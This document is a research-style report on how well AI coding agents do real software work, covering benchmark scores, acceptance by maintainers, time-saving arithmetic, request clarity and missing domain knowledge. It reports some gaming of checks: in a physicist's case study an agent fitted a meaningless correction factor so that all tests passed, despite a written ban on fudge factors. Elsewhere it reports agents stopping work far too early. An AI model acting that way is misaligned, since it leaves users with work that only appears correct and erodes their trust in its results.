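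A patch must meet some of the standards, called blockers, to be mergeable. Others, such as readability, only affect its score. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. Other checks look for edits outside the task's scope, and a language model judges style.

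In one example, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the function's current destination. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would not have caught the problem. But if someone later changes where warnings go, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the old one. The maintainers made this a blocker.

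Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the most recent version in October, with larger tasks and more blockers. This version also checks whether an agent does things that the request only implies, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. OpenAI has since adopted this version for its own announcements. GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

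The share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the FrontierCode score, because a patch that misses any blocker gets zero and a patch that meets them all may still lose points for style. FrontierCode's tasks are also much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the difference between 45.5% on FrontierCode and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified does not measure the effect of stricter review alone. METR's design avoids this problem by applying both standards to the same patches.

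In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, at 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. Some of the rise may come from Cognition's changes to the benchmark, but a gain of 20 points in under five months makes it unlikely that the quality of AI-written code has stopped improving.

Top scores on other new benchmarks with stricter or more realistic standards are also well below those on SWE-bench Verified. On Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the highest "tasteful" solve rate at 34.7% (Ehrenberg, 2026). Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on private code licensed from companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, on only ten tasks. In Endor Labs' tests, Claude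 Fable 5.2 wrote working code for 64.8% of tasks but secure code for only 36.9%.

These benchmarks all come from companies that sell coding tools, data or security products, and a hard benchmark can help advertise those products. Still, the results are consistent with METR's finding that working code is often not good enough, and they extend it to newer models. None of the benchmarks measures how large METR's 24-point gap would be today.

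*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by agents after they were merged into real projects, and compared them with merged human work in the same projects. The odds that a change would later need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. The difference is modest, and the agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes. But the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged, so closer review might not have caught them.

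These pull requests had all passed real review, sometimes after several rounds of changes, so they do not show how often maintainers reject agents' work. But they suggest that agents' accepted work holds up only somewhat worse than people's.

### How much acceptance an agent needs to save time

The difference between passing tests and passing review can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand, or 600 minutes in all. Describing each task to an agent and reviewing its attempt takes 25 minutes. As in the invoice example, the developer redoes any failed tasks by hand.

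With an acceptance rate of $p$, the total time in minutes is

$$10 \times \bigl(25 + 60\,(1-p)\bigr) = 850 - 600\,p$$

At 80% acceptance, the developer spends 250 minutes on describing and reviewing and another 120 on redoing two tasks, which makes 370. At 40%, there are six tasks to redo and the total is 610 minutes, slightly worse than working without the agent. The two methods take equally long when $850 - 600p = 600$, which gives

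$$p = \frac{25}{60} \approx 42\%$$

In general, the break-even rate is the time spent on describing and reviewing divided by the time the task takes by hand.

Suppose that the agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks like these. A manager who assumes that maintainers would merge all the passing work would expect to save almost four hours. But if maintainers would merge only half of it, as METR found for older models, the acceptance rate is 40% and using the agent wastes ten minutes.

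The break-even rate depends heavily on the size of the task. If a fix takes 15 minutes by hand and ten minutes to describe and review, an agent has to succeed two times in three to break even. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are about that small. If a task takes 16 hours by hand and two hours to describe and review, one success in eight is enough. An agent can therefore be worth using on large tasks even if it usually fails, as long as reviewing takes much less time than doing the work.

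Faults that reviewers miss add to the total time. If one in ten accepted changes later needed an hour of fixes, the total at 80% acceptance would rise from 370 minutes to 418.

Repairs can make up for much of this. If a rejected attempt takes 20 minutes to repair instead of 60 to redo, the ten tasks take 370 minutes at 40% acceptance, the same as at 80% acceptance with every failure redone by hand. Quick repairs can therefore save as much time as doubling the acceptance rate, but a benchmark that records only passes and failures doesn't measure repair time.

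## How much of software work is well specified

An agent can save time only on tasks that someone can hand over to it. People arguing about how much software work can be handed over often cite how little of their time developers spend writing code, which doesn't measure the share of requests that arrive well specified. Developers may get perfectly clear requests even if they code for only four hours a week, or have to guess what is wanted even if they code all day.

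### How developers spend their week

For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024. They invited 6,000 people at random, and 484 reported how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the past five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The developers said coding would take about 20% of an ideal week.

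The 11% is low partly because debugging, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) had their own categories. Microsoft was also making a security push, which may have displaced ordinary work. Only 8% of the people invited replied.

Other studies give higher figures. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the market research firm IDC and a 2025 survey of 3,500 people by the software company Atlassian, which both put the share at 16%. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) spent 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Writing, debugging and testing code therefore took about 53% of their time, and they used AI most for these tasks.

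Writing code seems to take between a tenth and a third of a developer's week, and related work can bring the total to about half. These figures come mostly from people's own estimates. Kumar and colleagues' data also predate most use of coding agents, which may have changed how developers spend their time.

### How many requests arrive clear

Nobody seems to have estimated, from a representative sample, what share of software requests are well specified. To do so, researchers would need to sample requests at random from many firms and have people judge whether each request, together with the code, was enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. Existing studies measure related things.

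The broadest data come from *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, in which Chen and Stratton used AI to sort about 17 million work items from 500 firms into 12 categories. Before firms adopted AI tools, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were in categories that rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company. But the categories describe the type of work, not how clearly it was specified. User interface changes count toward the 54%, so it could easily include a request as vague as "Customers find the invoices confusing". Security work doesn't count toward it, though some security tasks are clearly specified.

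Developers' requests to coding agents are more direct evidence. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions between developers and agents, with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained almost nothing beyond a description of the problem or the wanted feature, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

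That does not mean 88% of real requests are poorly specified. One example in the paper is a request to fix a server that crashes on empty input. The code may make the right behaviour obvious, or it may leave open whether the server should reject the empty input or ignore it. Developers may also keep the first message short because they expect to send more.

Developers usually do send more after the opening message, at least on larger pieces of work. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 298 tasks from recorded sessions, and 87.6% of them relied on something the developer wrote after the opening message. The sample leaves out changes of fewer than 100 lines, for which one message is more likely to be enough. Some of the later messages only approved a plan the agent had proposed.

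*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) collected 132 requests that developers had typed into Meta's coding assistant. It included only conversations with a single request that tests could check, which should favour clear requests. Even so, many used unexplained internal names or referred to earlier changes by number. Formal issue reports also leave out requirements. The 163 real issues in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) omitted an average of 4.5 that mattered to the solution.

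First requests evidently leave out a lot of information. We still don't know how often this leaves the right result undetermined, or how often a competent reader could work out what's missing from the code. We can't estimate either from SWE-bench Verified, because its reviewers deliberately removed unclear issues.

### What a given share would do to output

Even a rough share is useful, because it limits how much a fast agent can do for total output. Suppose that AI does a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A week's work then takes $(1-s)+s/k$ of a week, so total output rises by a factor of

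$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If $s$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 10, output rises by a factor of 1.37. Faster agents would add little, since even if they worked instantly the factor would be only $1/0.7$, or 1.43. If $s$ is 0.8, the same tenfold speed-up raises output by a factor of 3.57.

| Share of working time that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
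|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 53% | 1.55 | 1.91 | 2.13 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The 11% row shows what would happen if AI sped up only what the Microsoft developers called coding. The 53% row adds debugging and testing, using the figures from the study of 21 developers. The value of $s$ should be the share of *time* spent on work an agent can speed up, and neither share is quite right because some coding time goes to vague requests. The 54% from Chen and Stratton is a share of tasks rather than time, and a task may take ten minutes or two weeks.

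$k$ has to include the time a person spends requesting and checking the work. In the invoice example, an agent that never failed gave a speed-up of only 3, so a value of 10 is generous for small tasks.

The formula also assumes a fixed mix of work. If code gets cheaper, firms may ask for more of it, and the number of finished tasks could rise faster than the formula predicts, though the extra tasks may be less important. Chen and Stratton found that the 54% share rose by only one percentage point when firms adopted early tools (GitHub Copilot or Cursor), but they warn that agents may have very different effects.

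Developers must also be able to spend the saved time on other tasks. If a developer finishes the invoice code by eleven but can't reach the accountant until Thursday, the saved hours are useful only if another task is ready to start.

This formula limits the gain from speeding up only one part of the work. It doesn't show that AI can't do much for software output, though people sometimes use it to argue that. If AI did 30% of the work ten times faster and the other 70% one and a half times as fast, output would roughly double, which is far more than instant coding alone could achieve. At Anthropic, coding may already be fast enough for the other work to matter more. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security do instead.

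### Why the order of the work matters

Two jobs can have the same share of well-specified work and gain very different amounts from AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that all have to be finished. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain in the paper, and then a person checks only the last one.

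In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps in a row, and the data scientist checks only the report. That check takes the same effort however many steps AI did before it. Letting AI fetch the data can therefore make sense even if the data scientist is better at it, because if the data scientist did that step, it would add another handover.

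An invented example shows how much the order of steps can matter. Suppose a job has ten steps of 20 minutes each, and five of them are well specified. Handing work to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes, however many steps the agent does. If the five well-specified steps come one after another, the developer spends 100 minutes on the vague steps and 15 on a single handover. The job then takes 115 minutes instead of 200, a speed-up of 1.7 times. If well-specified and vague steps alternate, the developer needs five handovers, which take 75 minutes. The job then takes 175 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.1 times.

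Software work often alternates between finding out what people need and changing the software. For the invoice feature, someone phones the clinics, an agent changes the billing records, someone asks about refunds, an agent changes the layout, and a bookkeeper looks at the result and wants something else.

Long chains also need reliable agents. In the same example, suppose the developer has to hand over and check the whole chain again whenever any step fails. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the five-step chain takes 19 minutes of human time on average. At 80%, it takes 46 minutes. At two-thirds, the chain succeeds only about once in eight attempts and takes 114 minutes, longer than doing the five steps by hand. Under this model, a modest improvement in reliability can turn a chain that wastes time into one that saves a lot of it, so small gains from the agents of 2025 would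 not rule out large ones later.

The data fit the model only loosely. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined a US government list of the tasks in each occupation with human ratings of which tasks suit AI and Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, those where these tasks were more scattered through the sequence of work used AI for fewer of them. However, a GPT model supplied the order of the tasks, and other differences between the occupations might explain the result.

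### Tests with missing detail

Several experiments in 2026 removed details from tasks to see what agents would do. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to resemble real requests, without changing the code or the tests. All seven models they tried solved fewer of the rewritten tasks than of the originals, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best on both versions, solved 53.9% of the original tasks and 45.9% of the rewritten ones.

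Casual wording made little difference. For bug fixes, saying what the program should do instead added about eight points, so a developer could recover most of the loss by adding a sentence. Steps for reproducing the bug and information about the user's system added no measurable benefit.

A fall of 6.4 points is small given how much the two kinds of request differ, perhaps because agents can infer a lot from the code. But a model that has memorized a fix from training doesn't need the description, so the effect may be larger on unfamiliar code. None of the seven models was a leading one, and leading models might be better at inferring what a request leaves out.

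It also matters which kind of detail is unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or summarising access logs. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When the context was unclear, they used more computation, perhaps because they had to search for the right data.

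When constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only two points, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73 points. The larger drop is partly by design, because the graders enforced rules that the agents had never seen. It is still a practical problem, because finished work that breaks an unstated rule can look fine, whereas a developer notices at once when an agent doesn't finish.

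In both experiments the agents had no one to answer their questions, whereas a contractor would ask the client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions in *SWE-Clar*, using 100 tasks they built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second AI, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and succeeded only if the software passed every test.

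Two of the models also did the tasks with no questions allowed and with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Stronger models did better. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the nine models that could ask questions, at 67%.

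The scores without questions are weak evidence of the agents' judgement, because the tests start the program in a particular way and require particular inputs and outputs that a person given the same incomplete request could not have guessed either. The gap between the second and third columns is more informative because it reflects what the agents failed to find out or misunderstood when the answers were available.

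Real clients would be harder to question than the simulated one, which was always available, never changed its mind, and had its answers checked by a third AI before the agent saw them. The instructions also told the agents to ask about critical details. Without that instruction, agents may not ask about the right things. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions their agents did ask would fix some of the unfinished work but leave most of the constraint violations.

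In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. This suggests that an agent could often ask most of its questions early and then work through one long chain of steps. But in the multi-session coding tasks that Lu, Zeng and colleagues studied, 33 of the 40 later sessions added, changed or clarified requirements.

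### Checkable and open-ended work

In *SWE-Clar*, the client already knows the answer to every question, but a client may not be able to answer questions about "Customers find the invoices confusing". The clinics don't know what would help them, and the firm doesn't know whether better invoices would keep any customers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI is advancing much faster on work that is easy to verify than on open-ended work, a gap they describe as a "growing chasm". They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they say most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, so they expect those measurements to mislead.

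Kapoor and colleagues' first test asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. This is good evidence that a gap between performance on well-specified and open-ended work existed in 2026, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require tracking both kinds of work over time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

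Research papers are also a demanding standard, and many developers never do anything so open-ended. Most vague requests at a software firm probably fall between an Upwork job, where the client knows the answer, and a research project, where nobody does. If most are closer to the Upwork job, the gap matters less for software than for science.

Some gap between AI's performance on well-specified tasks and on open-ended work will probably last, since reinforcement learning works best where success is quick to confirm. Slow or vague results also make progress on open-ended work hard to measure, so AI could be improving at it faster than the evidence shows.

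### Could agents make vague work clear?

Firms can use agents to draft specifications, build prototypes and revise them when users react, so the share of software work that is well specified could grow. This may be the best reason to doubt that the share measured today will limit what AI can do in a few years.

Agents can already write a good specification once people have said what they want. To build their tasks, Lu, Zeng and colleagues had an AI turn whole conversations into task descriptions. Engineers who had written the original code for 28 of the tasks then reviewed the descriptions. They accepted the description in all 52 reviews and called it an exact match in 85% of them.

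Agents do much worse if the people have said little. When the AI saw only the opening message, its descriptions covered 49% of the requirements in tasks that took one session and 26% in tasks that took several. With the whole conversation, it covered 78% and 75%. Most of the difference was information that the developers supplied along the way, and better writing could not have replaced it. (A better agent might have asked for it sooner.)

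Prototypes should help with requirements that people discover only when they see something working. An agent could make three versions of the dental invoice in a morning, and a bookkeeper could choose one without describing what was wrong with the old one. The amount of rethinking in later sessions suggests this would often be useful.

Some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at responding to users. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions and had an AI play the original user and step in when the agent went wrong. Stronger agents generally finished more tasks and needed fewer corrections. The real sessions also include some bad failures, such as one from *SWE-chat* in which an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

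The gain from making vague work clear depends on how much human time that takes. Suppose 12 hours of a 40-hour week are well specified and AI does that work ten times faster. This is the 30% row of the earlier table, with output up by a factor of 1.37. If agents could also turn another 12 hours of vague work into clear work without using any human time, the factor would rise to 2.17. If the developer spent three hours answering questions and trying prototypes, it would be 1.87, still a large improvement. If this took all 12 hours, the developer would be slightly worse off than if the extra work had been left vague, because the agent would still need some time to do it.

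Some of the delay is also outside the developer's control. If bookkeepers send invoices once a month, the firm learns only once a month whether the new version works, even if the agent rebuilt it in ten minutes. More prototypes don't help much if users have no time to look at them.

No one seems to have measured whether the well-specified share of software work is growing. Repeating the comparison by Kim and colleagues on newer sessions would not settle this, because developers who trust their agents may write shorter, vaguer opening messages while the agents get better at working out what developers mean.

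## Knowledge that the task description leaves out

Developers can keep requests short because they rely on domain knowledge, the knowledge of a particular codebase, organisation, user group or technical field that the task description leaves out. Agents can get some of the four main kinds of domain knowledge much more easily than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Has anyone written it down? | Can an agent get it? | What happens without it |
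|---|---|---|---|
| The codebase and the reasons for its design | The code, yes; the reasons, only partly | By reading the code and its history, though some reasons exist only in people's memories | Changes that work but clash with the design |
| The organisation and its users | Some of it, scattered across messages and support records | With access to those records, or by asking the right person | A feature nobody wanted, or a broken unwritten rule |
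| A specialist field, such as physics or tax | Mostly, in textbooks, papers and laws | Usually, though it may not notice when a rule applies | Plausible results that are wrong |
| Rare languages and tools | Usually, in manuals | By reading the manual and trying things out | Error messages and made-up commands |

These kinds of knowledge overlap. If the dental software firm's odd refund rule comes from a tax law, someone has to know the law and also know that the firm's invoices fall under it. Some gaps in knowledge take much longer to notice than others. A program in a language the agent barely knows usually fails within seconds, but an invoice with the wrong tax may look fine until an audit.

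### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers can never fully write down what they know about a program. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the real world and why it is the way it is, and can see how a change would best fit in. Naur considered this theory the main product of programming, with the code and documentation secondary.

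Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group got the full code, the documentation, written design discussions and personal advice. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

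This anecdote shows only that documents were not enough for one capable team. Naur went further and called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documentation alone. He argued that a good change depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture what makes two faces alike. That is a good argument against rulebooks, but a weaker one against AI systems, which learn to recognise faces from examples without anyone stating the criteria. *Holding A Theory*, a post on the blog codepoetics, argues that code carries traces of its makers' theory and that language models are unusually good at following these traces, though the models lack the theory itself.

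Naur also expected programs to decay when people changed them without the theory. Programs seem to decay in a similar way when agents work on them alone. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), where agents kept extending a program over many rounds, the code became needlessly long about seven times as fast as code in 473 human projects, and its structure deteriorated about five times as fast. Agents' code seems to decay less in real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and comparable human contributors, and found that no agent's code needed more maintenance per line over 90 days than the humans' code. However, maintainers who knew the projects had probably kept out the worst changes, and 90 days is short compared with Naur's ten years.

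### Contractors and maintainers on the same tasks

METR measured how much this knowledge affects speed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from one of METR's codebases. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but only four tasks have times for both groups.

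| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min |
| Change the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min |

The comparison is rough because the contractor's solution to the weighting task still needed changes before anyone could merge it, and the contractor who did half of the two-part issue worked on a slightly different version.

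Kwa and colleagues also tested three AI models on these issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. None of them succeeded in adding the comments in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the models could use the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. Those models are long out of date, so the comparison between contractors and maintainers is now more useful than the one with AI.

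Whether an agent is "human-level" therefore depends on which human it is compared with. An agent that matches a contractor on 90-minute tasks may match a maintainer only on tasks of five or ten minutes. The contractor is the right standard for a firm that would otherwise hire one, but a firm whose employees already know the code should compare the agent with them.

Maintainers also judged solutions faster than contractors, taking an average of 3.5 minutes rather than eight, and agreed with each other much more often. The same agent could save a newcomer hours but slow a maintainer down. If writing the request took no time, a maintainer would break even on time across these four tasks only if about 40% of the agent's attempts were acceptable, compared with 9% for a contractor.

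The gap probably shrinks on longer tasks. A reply under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that the maintainers were applying months of learning to a few minutes of work. If a newcomer needs $L$ minutes to learn the code and the task itself takes $w$ minutes, the newcomer takes

$$\frac{L+w}{w} = 1 + \frac{L}{w}$$

times as long as the maintainer. METR's four tasks fit this well, because the contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. With $L$ at 80 minutes, an eight-hour task would take a newcomer only 1.17 times as long.

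Longer tasks usually involve more of the codebase, so $L$ would grow too. The guess in the reply is that a month-long task would take a newcomer two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field. Even so, the choice of human for comparison should matter less for the week-long tasks that agents can now finish than for the small fixes that take up much of a maintainer's day.

### Working in unfamiliar code

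jsdom is a program of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. In March and April 2025 its only active maintainer did 19 tasks on it for a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. METR allowed AI on nine of the tasks.

The maintainer was most surprised by how badly the agent's code fitted in with the existing code. When the agent wrote tests, it left out the link to the bug report, or made up new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported, even though neighbouring folders were full of correct examples. The maintainer thought such details hardly matter in a new or throwaway project, but consistency matters in a million lines of code, so the agent's work needed constant checking.

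The AI also made mistakes about web standards, which are public and almost as precise as code. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the current standard doesn't contain, apparently because older parts of the standard had similar ones. The maintainer expected better tools to solve many of these problems, and tools have improved a lot since then.

AI models have scored lower on private company code than on public code. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks but only 14.9% of a separate set from private company code, according to Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. In 2026, the newer Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to the AI tools company Morph. Its proportional drop was 16%, compared with 35% for GPT-5 and 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, and its score on private code was more than twice either model's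 score on public code.

Some of the remaining gap may come from models having seen the public solutions in training. The private tasks, like the public ones, don't test unwritten knowledge much because, as Scale Labs explains, people added the missing context.

Results from real projects suggest that the project affects agents' work more than people's. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that the time to resolve pull requests varied more between projects for agents than for people, with a variance ratio of 1.76. Local knowledge could explain this, but so could projects' different attitudes to AI contributions.

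### An invalid calculation that passed its tests

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a case in which the missing knowledge was physics. Nguyen, a physicist, spent 12 working days supervising Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The correct values for the tests came from an established program, CLASS-PT.

By comparing its results with those numbers, the agent solved 10 of the 15 problems that Nguyen recorded. Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that some values were the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist.

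The first was a flawed design. Galaxies' motion changes where they appear to be along our line of sight, so one blurring effect in the calculation depends on direction, but the agent had assumed it was the same in all directions. It spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting numbers in a design that could never work, with errors of 8% to 86%. Nguyen suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong, but the agent kept it. Once Nguyen named the missing effect, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1% to 2%.

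The agent had found the right method in CLASS-PT's code at the start of the project, but had not connected it with the failing tests. Similarly, Naur argued that people understand Newton's mechanics only if they can recognise the situations where it applies.

Two of the nine outputs were still slightly wrong. The agent tried different values for a correction factor, found that 0.27 brought every output within 1% of the reference, and committed the change. All the tests passed. Nguyen asked what the factor stood for in the theory, but it had no theoretical meaning. The agent had fitted it to one set of assumptions about the universe, and the code would have given wrong predictions under any other. The correct solution took three lines of code and didn't need a tuned factor.

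This is one project, and its supervisor judged which problems had needed a supervisor. Nguyen doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, so the case provides little evidence about speed. It does show that expert checking can be essential even when an agent solves most of the problems. Tests run under several sets of assumptions can catch errors like the 0.27 factor, so experts can put some of their knowledge into better tests.

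Another physicist had a much easier time. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, found agents "extremely effective" at calculations about the strong nuclear force, which split into steps that each have their own check. Once an agent had finished one calculation, its instructions worked well for similar ones, which then took hours and little human effort. An agent's success in a specialist field may therefore depend less on how advanced the field is than on whether someone can check each step.

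### Business systems with long written requirements

Agents can do poorly even when people write nearly everything down, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main obstacle. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents very detailed requirements for 30 business systems, each with parts such as a database, a user interface and access rules. The requirements averaged 4,363 lines, and separate notes settled ambiguities such as what should happen when a user deletes something. Claude Opus 4.7 got the best score, 20.68%.

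Most failures came before business rules mattered. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the systems that two agents built. In 63.5% of cases, the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it opened but lacked essential structure. Unfinished business rules were the main problem in only 3.8%. Some agents stopped far too early. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 spent an average of about seven minutes on each system.

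But if a system doesn't run, nobody can tell whether its refund rules are right, and the automated grader skips any check that depends on a failed one. Scores were lower for commerce and finance systems than for security and infrastructure, which might mean that business rules are hard for agents too. Newer models may get past set-up much more often, and their results would be better evidence of how agents handle the rules.

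### Languages that are new to the developer

Agents seem much better at supplying knowledge of programming languages. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and compared those who had adopted Claude Code with those who would adopt it later. They dated adoption from each developer's first public commit that named Claude as a co-author. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The number of new languages a developer started using rose by 1.2, from about 0.3.

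About two-thirds of the rise remained when Quispe and Xu left out every commit that credited Claude, though developers may have used AI for some of the remaining commits too. The rise was still 1.6 languages when they ignored the languages in each developer's first Claude commit. They found no effect when they ran the analysis as if each developer had adopted Claude Code a year earlier. New languages were most common among developers who had previously used few, as one would expect if agents were supplying the missing knowledge.

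The jump from 0.9 looks larger than it is because that average counts months without public work as zero. In months when the developers wrote code, they already used an average of 2.9 languages. Adoption also came with about 35 extra commits that month, and more work tends to involve more languages. Among developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months, the rise was 2.1 languages. In the full sample, the rise shrank to 1.2 languages after one month and 0.7 after two, and later approached zero.

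A developer may also install Claude Code because they have already decided to start a project in Rust, so Quispe and Xu call their result an association. Even so, many developers published code in languages they had not used in the previous months or years, which suggests that unfamiliar languages are no longer much of a barrier. The study doesn't measure code quality. AI models may also work very well in the languages that were new to these developers, so the results provide little evidence about rare languages.

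### Can documentation, long context and stored notes fill the gap?

Sean Goedecke argues in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that agents do build theories of a codebase. In their logs, they guess how the code works, test the guess and revise it, and they sometimes find a bug before Goedecke does. But they have to rebuild those theories every session. That may not take long if the knowledge is in the files, because an agent can read in minutes what would take a contractor an hour.

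Stored notes also help. Nguyen's agent kept a log of what it had tried, which stopped later sessions from repeating dead ends. The jsdom maintainer improved one prompt until the agent could write three or four tests in a row without corrections, and could reuse that prompt when a session went wrong. But good notes take time to write, and the maintainer doubted that a permanent set of rules would save enough time over nine tasks to justify writing it. If notes take five hours to write and save ten minutes per task, they make up for that time after 30 tasks, which a team that uses agents every day would soon reach.

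A longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, helps less in a big company. Two company codebases in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) averaged more than 100,000 files, compared with about 3,000 for open-source projects. At 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per file, 100,000 files come to 100 million tokens, a hundred times what a million-token context can hold. The agent has to search the codebase because it can't read it all at once, so it needs some idea of what to look for.

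An agent may fail even when it has the right text. Nguyen's written instructions banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary parameter and didn't see that the rule applied. Naur's second group of programmers had the same trouble with the compiler's documentation. Newer models may be better at seeing when a rule applies, but longer notes alone would not have solved the problem.

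Notes also can't contain what nobody has thought to write down. The accountant may not realise that the refund rule is unusual until an agent breaks it. Naur's original group did much of its teaching this way, by reviewing the other group's proposals. A firm can add each correction to its notes, so the notes should improve, but an expert still has to spot the mistakes. And until someone has tried the new invoices, an agent can't learn from any document whether clinics will like them.

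Another solution is for the people who have this knowledge to build the software themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how reliable the resulting software is. A bookkeeper who built a tool to split invoices would notice a wrong refund at once, but might never notice a security hole.

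## How AI does on whole paid jobs

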